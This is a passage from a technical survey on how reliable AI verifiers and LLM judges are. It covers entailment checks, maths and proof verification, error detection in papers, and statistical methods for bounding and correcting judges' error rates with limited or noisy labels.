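| Property | Direction of error | Size of effect | Measurable on a new input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim copies the document's wording | False acceptance | About half of unsupported claims accepted at high overlap in summaries and long answers (Godbole and Jia) | Yes |
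| Claim paraphrases the document | False rejection | A consistent trend across five verifiers (Godbole and Jia) | Yes |
| Document split into chunks | False rejection | True acceptance 84% to 63% on WiCE, under 1 point on search-engine answers (Godbole and Jia) | Yes |
| Different model wrote the claims | False rejection | At most 4% of GPT-4's supported sentences rejected, at least 23% of Llama-2-70B's (Godbole and Jia) | Usually known |
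| Summaries instead of short answers | Both | Youden index 0.53 to 0.11, partly from cutting off documents (Faujdar and Kadvani) | Yes |
| Bare one-word or one-name answers | False rejection | Examples only (Faujdar and Kadvani) | Yes |
| Document of 100,000 tokens instead of 16,000 | Depends on the judge | Faulty summaries missed: 42% to 64% for DeepSeek-v3, 27% to 18% for DeepSeek-v4-flash (*LongNovel*) | Yes |
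| Claim contains "not" | Mostly false rejection | Accuracy 74% to 51% for Llama-3-8B (Seo and colleagues) | Yes |
| Some evidence missing | False acceptance, mainly by judges | 25% accepted by GPT-4o on HotpotQA, 10% by a classifier (Cheng and colleagues) | No |
| Error in the order of events | False acceptance | GPT-5.2 identifies 36%, against 83% of numerical errors (*LongNovel*) | No |

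## Where verifiers of answers and reasoning are reliable

An entailment model compares a claim with a document, but a verifier that checks the solution to a maths problem often has only the problem and the solution, so it has to work out whether the solution is right. To map where such a verifier is reliable, researchers look at the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and the verifier's own ability, since word overlap and document length are little help.

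In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured all three in one experiment. They collected 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each answered every problem 64 times. The same models then acted as verifiers, writing out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting an answer. Each verifier judged eight answers per problem from every model, four correct and four wrong where the samples allowed.

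An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key, so a right result reached by faulty reasoning was a good output. The difficulty score of a problem *x* was the average share of correct answers across the set of models *G*:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\hat p_g(x)$$

Here *p̂* is the share of a model's 64 answers that were correct. A high score means an easy problem.

### Problem difficulty

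Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The true acceptance rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest for every model family and in all three subject areas. The true rejection rate had no consistent trend.

The explanation Zhou and colleagues offer is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. Suppose a verifier did only this. Let *s* be its chance of solving the problem, and let *m* be the chance that, when both it and the answer are wrong, they are wrong in the same way. Then

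$$\text{TPR}=s,\qquad \text{TNR}=1-(1-s)\,m$$

A verifier that solves the problem itself and gets it wrong will reject a correct answer, because the two results differ. It will usually reject a wrong answer too, since two wrong answers to an open-ended maths problem seldom match. If the verifier solves 30% of problems correctly (*s*) and its wrong answers match the wrong answers it checks 5% of the time (*m*), it would accept only 30% of correct answers but still reject 96.5% of wrong ones. Many of those rejections would be correct only because the verifier reached a different wrong answer.

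Wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions. With three options, the chance *m* that two wrong answers match is about one half. A verifier that never solves the problem correctly then accepts no correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options.

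They also looked for direct evidence of this mechanism by having GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes GPT-4o made when solving the problems itself. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake. Faulty solving is therefore a large cause of wrong rejections, but most remain unexplained, and the figure relies on another model to spot the mistakes.

The lack of a trend in true rejection rates across problem difficulty may not apply to current models. When Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, both the true acceptance rate and the true rejection rate rose as problems got easier. Most frontier models now work this way, so it is safer to assume that both kinds of error become more common on hard problems until someone tests these models.

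A system can use difficulty to decide which verdicts to trust, even without the answer key that the score above requires. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with a difficulty estimate that needs no labels, the main trends held. But the score is relative to the fifteen models that produced it, so a problem that was hard for them may be easy for a model released a year later.

### The model that wrote the answer

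Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but verifiers catch a smaller share of them. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared them on problems where every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the difference isn't simply explained by the stronger model failing on harder problems. The acceptance rate for correct answers changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for answers from the strongest models.

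Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or never reach a final answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these faults in answers from stronger models.

These results also show that the solve-and-compare explanation is incomplete. A verifier that only compared results would reject nearly every wrong maths answer, whichever model produced it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, so the solutions it read must often have influenced its verdicts.

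A verifier's performance envelope can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of the correct answers from both Llama and Qwen3, and half of each model's answers are correct. About 25% of the Llama answers it accepts would be wrong, compared with 47% of the Qwen3 answers. Qwen3, the stronger model, would have to be right 72% of the time for its accepted answers to be as trustworthy as Llama's. A model in training improves continually, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's accuracy measured beforehand does little to predict how robust it will be.

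Weaker models gain more from having their answers verified, for the same reason. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B answered correctly 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### The verifier's own ability

Averaged over all problems, models that solve more problems are also better verifiers, and the relationship is nearly linear. This relationship changes when problems are separated by difficulty. The approximate figures below are for maths.

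| Average share of answers correct | Verifiers compared | Share each solves itself | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 0.70 for both |
| 40–50% | A mid-strength model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% for both | About 0.1 apart |

On hard problems, models that were better at solving were no better at verifying. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even their best model solved too few of these problems to verify solutions to them well. If so, the plateau is specific to that generation of models, and a verifier that can solve most of the problems could perform better. On easy problems, nearly every model gets the right answer, and verifiers differ in whether they detect subtle flaws in another solver's reasoning.

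A model's score on a maths benchmark is a poor substitute for testing it as a verifier, including when a newer model replaces an older judge. The score best predicts verification performance on problems of medium difficulty.

### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

Checking only the final answer can miss errors, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether verifiers could find such steps in *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Each solution went through three rounds of review.

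The grading counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked adequate justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of steps were correct, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct at every step. A solution passed a verifier only if the verifier accepted every step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
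|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 81% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 98% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 98% | 84% |

The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. Their high true acceptance rates therefore tell us little about their reliability, because their false acceptance rates are nearly as high. For example, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input, and a proof by cases that omitted a case.

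GPT-5 missed 21% of wrong steps but only 6% of wrong solutions. Under the grading rule, one mistake makes every step that depends on it wrong, so a verifier can reject a wrong solution by catching any one of several wrong steps. But it also rejects a correct solution if it wrongly flags any step, and GPT-5 rejected 14% of the correct solutions.

Even GPT-5's acceptances were not very trustworthy here, because 79% of all the solutions were wrong. It accepted 36 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, so 22% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 75%, barely better than if it had accepted every solution.

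The share of errors caught again depended on which model wrote the solution. All three frontier verifiers caught the largest share in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's familiarity with its own style can't fully explain why it did worst on its own work, because GPT-5 had the same difficulty.

Results on easier tests predicted performance on these problems poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, had led on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with easier problems and solutions written by weaker models. Its score for locating the first error, which combines the true acceptance and true rejection rates, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

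Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its combined score on steps from 61.5 to 74.6, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. OpenAI found that the benefit of reasoning also depends on who wrote the code being checked. As the reasoning budget shrank, its code reviewer's ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A performance envelope should therefore specify the reasoning budget along with the model version.

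Newer models catch more errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and rejected a step if any run rejected it, which caught about 90% of the wrong steps. This rule is stricter than a majority vote, which mostly reproduces the verifier's usual verdict. Additional runs can only add rejections, including rejections of correct steps.

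Barkallah and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by having a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check them separately. On Hard2Verify, this found about as many errors as checking the original proof and raised fewer false alarms. It also found substantially more errors than direct checking in a harder set of 100 research papers, which contained 109 mistakes that had not been planted and that the papers' authors later corrected. The false alarm rate on the papers is uncertain because some objections that match no known mistake may point to real errors that nobody has reported.

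### Verifying compared with solving

Pandit and colleagues tested the common assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one by having each of the three models that wrote solutions check its own. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. The researchers took this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check.

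The comparison supports much less than that. If a model writes a share *q* of its steps correctly, the share it judges correctly is

$$q\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-q)\cdot\text{TNR}$$

A verifier that accepts every step without reading it has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores exactly *q*, the same as solving. A verifier can exceed that score by catching a few errors while rejecting few correct steps. In Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of wrong steps. With 58% of steps correct, its TPR and TNR give a verification score of 63%, which would count as verifying better than solving.

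These models usually did better than blind acceptance when checking their own work, but this does not show that they could reliably recognise a sound proof they were unable to write. It also does not show that a weak model could check a strong one, and the results on author strength are evidence against that.

A clinical study, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has the same problem in a more serious form. In its system, one model identifies the type of reasoning a question needs, a solver answers it, a verifier checks the answer and a refiner makes corrections. Each question is whether a clinical statement follows from a short text. In causal attribution questions, the statement claims that a treatment worked, which usually requires a comparison group to support. Compositional grounding questions depend on several facts in combination.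 In one, the text describes an elderly leukaemia patient receiving fludarabine, a suitable drug, at about five times the standard daily dose and for nearly three times the standard duration.

Jullien and colleagues report verifier accuracy of 98–100% on causal attribution and 20–60% on compositional grounding, but their detailed results vary more. In the full system, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98% on causal attribution, while the other three models scored 60–82%. On compositional grounding, the four models scored 16–49%, or 25–90% when the system received the correct reasoning type in advance. Each reasoning type had only 20 questions, all generated from templates.

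In all 32 combinations of model, reasoning type and set-up that Jullien and colleagues tested, the verifier's accuracy is identical to the solver's initial accuracy, which is the score a verifier would get by accepting every answer. This casts doubt on their conclusion that models can reliably detect invalid reasoning even when they struggle to reason validly. The verifier's wrong rejections could also have cancelled its right ones exactly, but this is unlikely to have happened in all 32 cases. The 98% figure probably reflects how often the solver was right about causes, and the low figures how often it was wrong about combinations of facts.

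The study is decent evidence that combining several clinical facts is hard for these models, but it can't establish the verifier's performance envelope because it lacks separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers are harder to check than exam answers because errors can be in the data, the statistics, the design or the conclusions. Studies of this task usually report recall, the share of actual errors that the verifier finds. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Recall is equivalent to a true rejection rate calculated over individual errors instead of whole outputs.

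In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall on economics papers that evaluate the effects of policies. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, far too many for experts to check by hand. They developed an error classification called CRED and built a benchmark around it.

Progress on CRED was very fast. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30% of errors in papers that each contained one. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year. An envelope measured in early 2025 would have excluded almost this entire task, and one measured in February 2026 would have badly understated what models could do by the summer.

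However, 99% recall does not mean that 99% of the verifier's reports are correct. A verifier that reported every possible defect in every paper would have perfect recall and be useless. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, but on Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose a model for that test, so there is no precision figure for the model with 99% recall.

Precision also depends on the base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that detect fabricated citations, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models found over 90% of the fabrications but also flagged about 15% of genuine citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a rate *HALLMARK* describes as realistic for an academic venue, only 10–11% of the models' flags would be correct.

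Measuring precision takes a different experiment from measuring recall. To measure recall, researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many the verifier finds. They can't count every other report as a false alarm, because the paper may already have contained errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, measured recall with planted errors and precision by reviewing all 316 problems its checker reported in 60 papers.

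Verifiers also need to be tested separately on papers with several errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper has more than one error, but they tested only 18 model configurations on such papers, compared with 80 on papers with one error, and left out some of the newest models. How much this matters depends on what happens after the check. If one reported error is enough to send a paper back, additional errors give the verifier more chances to find one. But if the paper will be corrected and then relied on, the verifier has to find every error. With five errors and an independent five-in-six chance of finding each, it would find them all only 40% of the time. At 99% each, it would do so 95% of the time, but only if recall stayed as high as on papers with one error.

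A harder test gave much lower recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak also cites a test across eight subject areas in which the best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors.

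These results are compatible with the 99% on CRED. Litvak's papers came from another field and contained ten errors each, and the tests ended in June 2026, before Codex 5.6 Sol reached its score. Litvak also made the errors deliberately difficult, discarding an earlier set because the models found them too easily.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52 errors. In general, the systems that found more errors also made more comments. Some of the additional comments may be correct, but Litvak didn't measure how many, so part of the difference in recall could come from making more comments.

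Litvak also spread the planted errors evenly across categories, but real papers may have many more errors of some kinds than others. If verifiers miss the common kinds, recall will be lower on real papers than on the benchmark. Reweighting the results would require knowing how often each kind occurs, which can't be estimated from the verifiers' output for errors they never find.

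## Estimating error rates from limited and imperfect labels

The error rates in the last two sections came from samples of labelled cases. Before putting such a rate into a performance envelope, a team has to allow for chance variation in the sample and mistakes in the labels. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of labelling mistakes.

### How many labelled cases a bound needs

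A verifier that makes no errors on 20 cases may still have a true error rate of 10%, because a verifier that errs once in ten gets through 20 cases without an error about 12% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, turns this reasoning into a bound. Suppose the verifier makes *k* errors on *n* cases. The upper limit *U* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

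$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

A result this good would be even less likely at any higher error rate, so the team can state *U* as an upper bound on the error rate with confidence 1 − δ. With no errors in the sample, the equation reduces to (1 − *U*)ⁿ = δ. At 95% confidence, 59 error-free cases are enough to bound the error rate at 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% bound requires 299 error-free cases. If the verifier makes errors on the sample, the same bound requires a larger sample.

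| Errors in the sample | Cases for a 5% bound | Cases for a 1% bound | Cases per region for ten 1% bounds at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 924 |

Some papers use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For an error-free sample, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper limit as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This raises the required sample sizes from 59 to 72 cases and from 299 to 368. An envelope needs only the upper limit, so the smaller sample sizes apply.

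A verifier's true error rate must be well below the required upper bound for it to pass an error-free test reliably. A verifier with a true error rate of 0.5% meets a 1% bound, but has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. Larger samples can allow a few errors and bring the upper bound closer to the observed error rate. Two errors in 100 cases give an upper bound of 6.2%, while 200 errors in 10,000 give one of about 2.2%.

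Many papers report an error rate as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the sample contains no errors, that interval has zero width, however few cases there were. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls such intervals poor and erratic when a rate is close to 0 or 1 and the sample is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer because it contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is often wider than necessary.

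The cases must be a random sample of whatever the rate describes. To bound the share of accepted claims that are bad, a team labels accepted claims. To bound the false acceptance rate, it needs bad outputs, and if only 10% of outputs are bad, finding 299 of them takes about 2,990 labels. The cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine claims about one document may succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 59 claims about different documents. The team must also choose the verifier, its prompt and its threshold beforehand, because choosing a threshold on the same data makes the bound too optimistic.

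Dividing an envelope into regions multiplies the number of labeled cases needed. If a team states ten bounds with 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5% by dividing the 5% among the ten bounds, so each must hold with 99.5% confidence. At that confidence, a 1% bound on the error rate requires 528 error-free cases per region, or 5,280 across all ten. Most of the increase comes from needing a separate sample for each region. The Bonferroni figure is only slightly higher than necessary, since an exact calculation for ten independent samples still requires 525 cases per region.

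A region without labelled cases gets no bound. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which combines several Clopper–Pearson limits in a similar way, treats a category without examples as unsupported.

### Correcting an acceptance rate for the verifier's errors

A team often has a few hundred labelled cases and thousands of unlabelled verdicts. The share of outputs the verifier accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are good (the base rate). If the team knows the verifier's error rates, it can remove the bias.

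Let *p* be the observed acceptance rate and π the base rate. The verifier accepts a share TPR of the good outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so

$$p=\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{TNR}-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 62% of outputs, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8. The corrected base rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. To check this, take 1,000 outputs of which 600 are good. The judge accepts 540 of the good ones and 80 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 620, or 62%.

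Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects the total but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. It gives the base rate that a performance envelope needs, which can be used to calculate the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Here that share is 80 of 620, or 12.9%.

With these error rates, the raw acceptance rate overstates the share of good outputs when that share is below two thirds and understates it when the share is higher. If 90% of outputs were good, the judge would accept only 83%.

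The formula divides by the Youden index *J*, so the correction becomes unstable as the verdicts become less informative, and it is undefined at *J* = 0. Sampling error can also push the result below 0% or above 100%, in which case the usual practice is to set it to the nearer limit.

### Uncertainty in both samples

The corrected figure depends on an acceptance rate from one sample and on two error rates from another. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a confidence interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. For *n* unlabelled verdicts and a calibration set of *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad outputs, the variance is approximately

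$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

Only the first term shrinks as the judge gives more verdicts. In the example above, with 10,000 verdicts and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, an interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 61.0% to 63.0% and misses the true 60%. The full calculation gives 60% plus or minus 6.9 points, and an infinite number of verdicts would only reduce the margin to 6.7 points.

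Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7, 1,000 verdicts and 200 calibration labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true base rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw acceptance rate almost never did, except at the few base rates where the bias was small.

They also work out how to divide the labels between good and bad outputs. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

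$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

In the example, this means labelling 93 bad outputs and 107 good ones, so an even split is nearly as good. If the same judge accepted 90% of outputs, the formula would give about 27 bad outputs and 173 good ones. A team can get rough error rates for this calculation from a pilot of around ten labels of each kind.

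But a team with 200 labels could skip the judge, label 200 random outputs and count the good ones. In the example, that gives an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add no precision. If the TPR and TNR are equal, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that the judge helps only when both exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, it helps only for base rates between 17% and 83%, and base rates in finished products are often higher.

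Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The stronger reason to use the correction is that it remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. Old calibration labels can therefore be reused for new traffic.

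### Sharing one calibration set between models

That condition is hard to meet, because a verifier's error rates can depend heavily on which model wrote the outputs, as earlier sections showed. If a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and uses them to correct its verdicts on another's, the result can be less accurate than the raw verdicts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler estimated this difference in several ways.

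| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, Qwen's calibration set used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which was enough to reverse the raw comparison. The shared correction magnified this error when it should have removed it. Because it uses one TPR and TNR for both models, it divides the raw difference by *J*, and −12.7 divided by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 is about −33. The corrected interval excluded the true difference.

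Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, starts from the share of good outputs in a model's own labelled sample. It then adjusts this share according to how the judge's acceptance rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled outputs:

$$\hat\pi=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{unlabelled}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The version Fiedler used chooses the weight λ to reduce the variance. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this approach, which needs no model of the judge's errors, with corrections like Rogan and Gladen's. In biology, Fiedler's version found the right winner but overstated the lead, so none of the methods handled that comparison well.

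A user can correct for a judge's bias without knowing its cause. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student comparing two prompts, one of which includes an instruction to write plainly. The judge is biased towards long answers, so it scores the plain ones too low. The student labels 15 random answers per prompt without knowing which prompt produced them, and the correction uses those labels to account for the bias. This works only if the student picks the answers at random and labels them well.

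Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. These figures clearly revealed the problem in biology, where *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In maths, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Acceptable figures are therefore weak evidence that sharing a correction is safe, especially when two models perform similarly. Computing them also requires labels for both models, which cancels much of the labelling effort that sharing saves.

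### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling is simple and supports exact bounds, but it uses many labels on uninformative cases. A team that only needs the error rate among accepted claims can ignore the rejected ones. It can also divide the accepted claims into groups, such as those with high and low word overlap with the document, and sample each group separately.

Active testing uses a second model to predict which cases will be most informative to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters to choose test cases for the 70-billion-parameter model on four text classification tasks. Favoring difficult cases makes the estimated error rate too high unless the calculation gives them less weight. If a team labels half of the suspicious claims and a tenth of the others, each labeled suspicious claim should count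 twice and each of the other labeled claims ten times. Every case must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss errors in the cases that are left out.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random subsets of the data and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole dataset. Across 75 combinations of judge and scoring task, with 5 to 50 human labels, this lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection and reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels.

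The benefit in any single run is much less certain. *Metric Match* was closer to the truth than random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and a team will normally run the procedure once. Its advantage was greatest with very few labels. With 50 labels, it was closer in 47% to 53% of trials, depending on the measure of correlation.

*Metric Match* also suits an envelope poorly because it is designed to give a good single estimate and doesn't provide an interval. The Clopper–Pearson calculation doesn't apply to a subset chosen this way. Unell and colleagues mostly tested the method on correlations between graded scores, which provide little information about acceptance rates.

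Using more of a judge's verdicts can also add little to an estimate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between two answers, a correlation of only 0.18. The paper's method uses the judge's predictions only in regions where they match human labels well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human-labelled sample grouped by automatic score, and adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. This is sensible for a performance envelope because a plain random sample within each group keeps the bound easy to check.

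### Wrong and ambiguous labels in entailment benchmarks

Every calculation so far has assumed that the human label is correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* by Wooseok Seo, Seungju Han and colleagues (2025) tests that assumption for entailment. Its 1,749 claims come from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and exclude those that a language model classified as unverifiable. (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's study of economics papers is a separate work with the same main title.)

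Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes per claim for each annotator. The researchers therefore ran four models on the claims: o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. At least one model disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Three judges then assessed whether the dissenting model's explanation was complete, coherent and faithful to the evidence. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344 claims that remained.

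Seo, Han and colleagues reviewed 344 claims where a model gave a convincing argument against the label. The label was wrong for 117 of them (6.7% of the full set), the claim was ambiguous for 159 (9.1%), and the model was wrong for the other 68. The claim or its label therefore had a problem in 80% of these cases. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims to make a benchmark called ClearFacts, and collected the ambiguous claims in another called GrayFacts.

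The correct label for one ambiguous claim depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other claims are ambiguous because of vague wording, missing context or rounded numbers. Korman and colleagues raised this problem about entailment, noting that what a text supports can depend on the reader. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of ClearFacts but 69% of GrayFacts.

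Repairing the labels changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. The scores below are macro F1, which averages a verifier's performance on supported and unsupported claims.

| Verifier | Before repair | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
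| R1-distilled Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

A team choosing a verifier by its score on the original labels would have picked MiniCheck, which led o1 by 0.7 points, but o1 led by 4.2 points on the repaired labels.

The problems mostly affected claims labelled unsupported. Their number fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. The change was largest in the news summaries from AggreFact-CNN, where the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. This casts doubt on some of the worst false acceptance rates reported earlier, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's on that dataset, because some of those acceptances were probably correct. In ExpertQA, the number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29, and 14 claims were ambiguous.

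Seo, Han and colleagues point out that these percentages describe the filtered sample, not the original datasets. Nobody examined the other 1,405 claims, so some of their labels are probably wrong.

Automatic labels can also be wrong because the labeller applies the wrong criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 question-and-answer pairs. Some automatic labellers check whether an answer is faithful to a reference, although the benchmark is supposed to measure whether it is factually correct. These labellers tend to mark correct answers as hallucinations. Using a more capable model as the labeller doesn't necessarily help, because the criterion is still wrong.

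### The limit that label errors set

Wrong labels put a limit on how small an error rate anyone can measure. Let *e* be the verifier's true error rate and *r* the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. With only two possible labels, the verifier disagrees with the label when exactly one of them is wrong, so its apparent error rate is

$$e(1-r)+(1-e)r$$

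If a verifier's true error rate *e* is 1%, the label error rate *r* is 6.7%, and the two kinds of error are independent, the verifier will appear to err on 7.6% of binary cases. A larger sample would estimate that apparent rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to 1%. Even a perfect verifier would appear to err 6.7% of the time, and it would have less than a 2% chance of showing no errors in the 59 cases needed for a 5% bound.

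A team could try to remove the effect of wrong labels by solving the equation for *e*:

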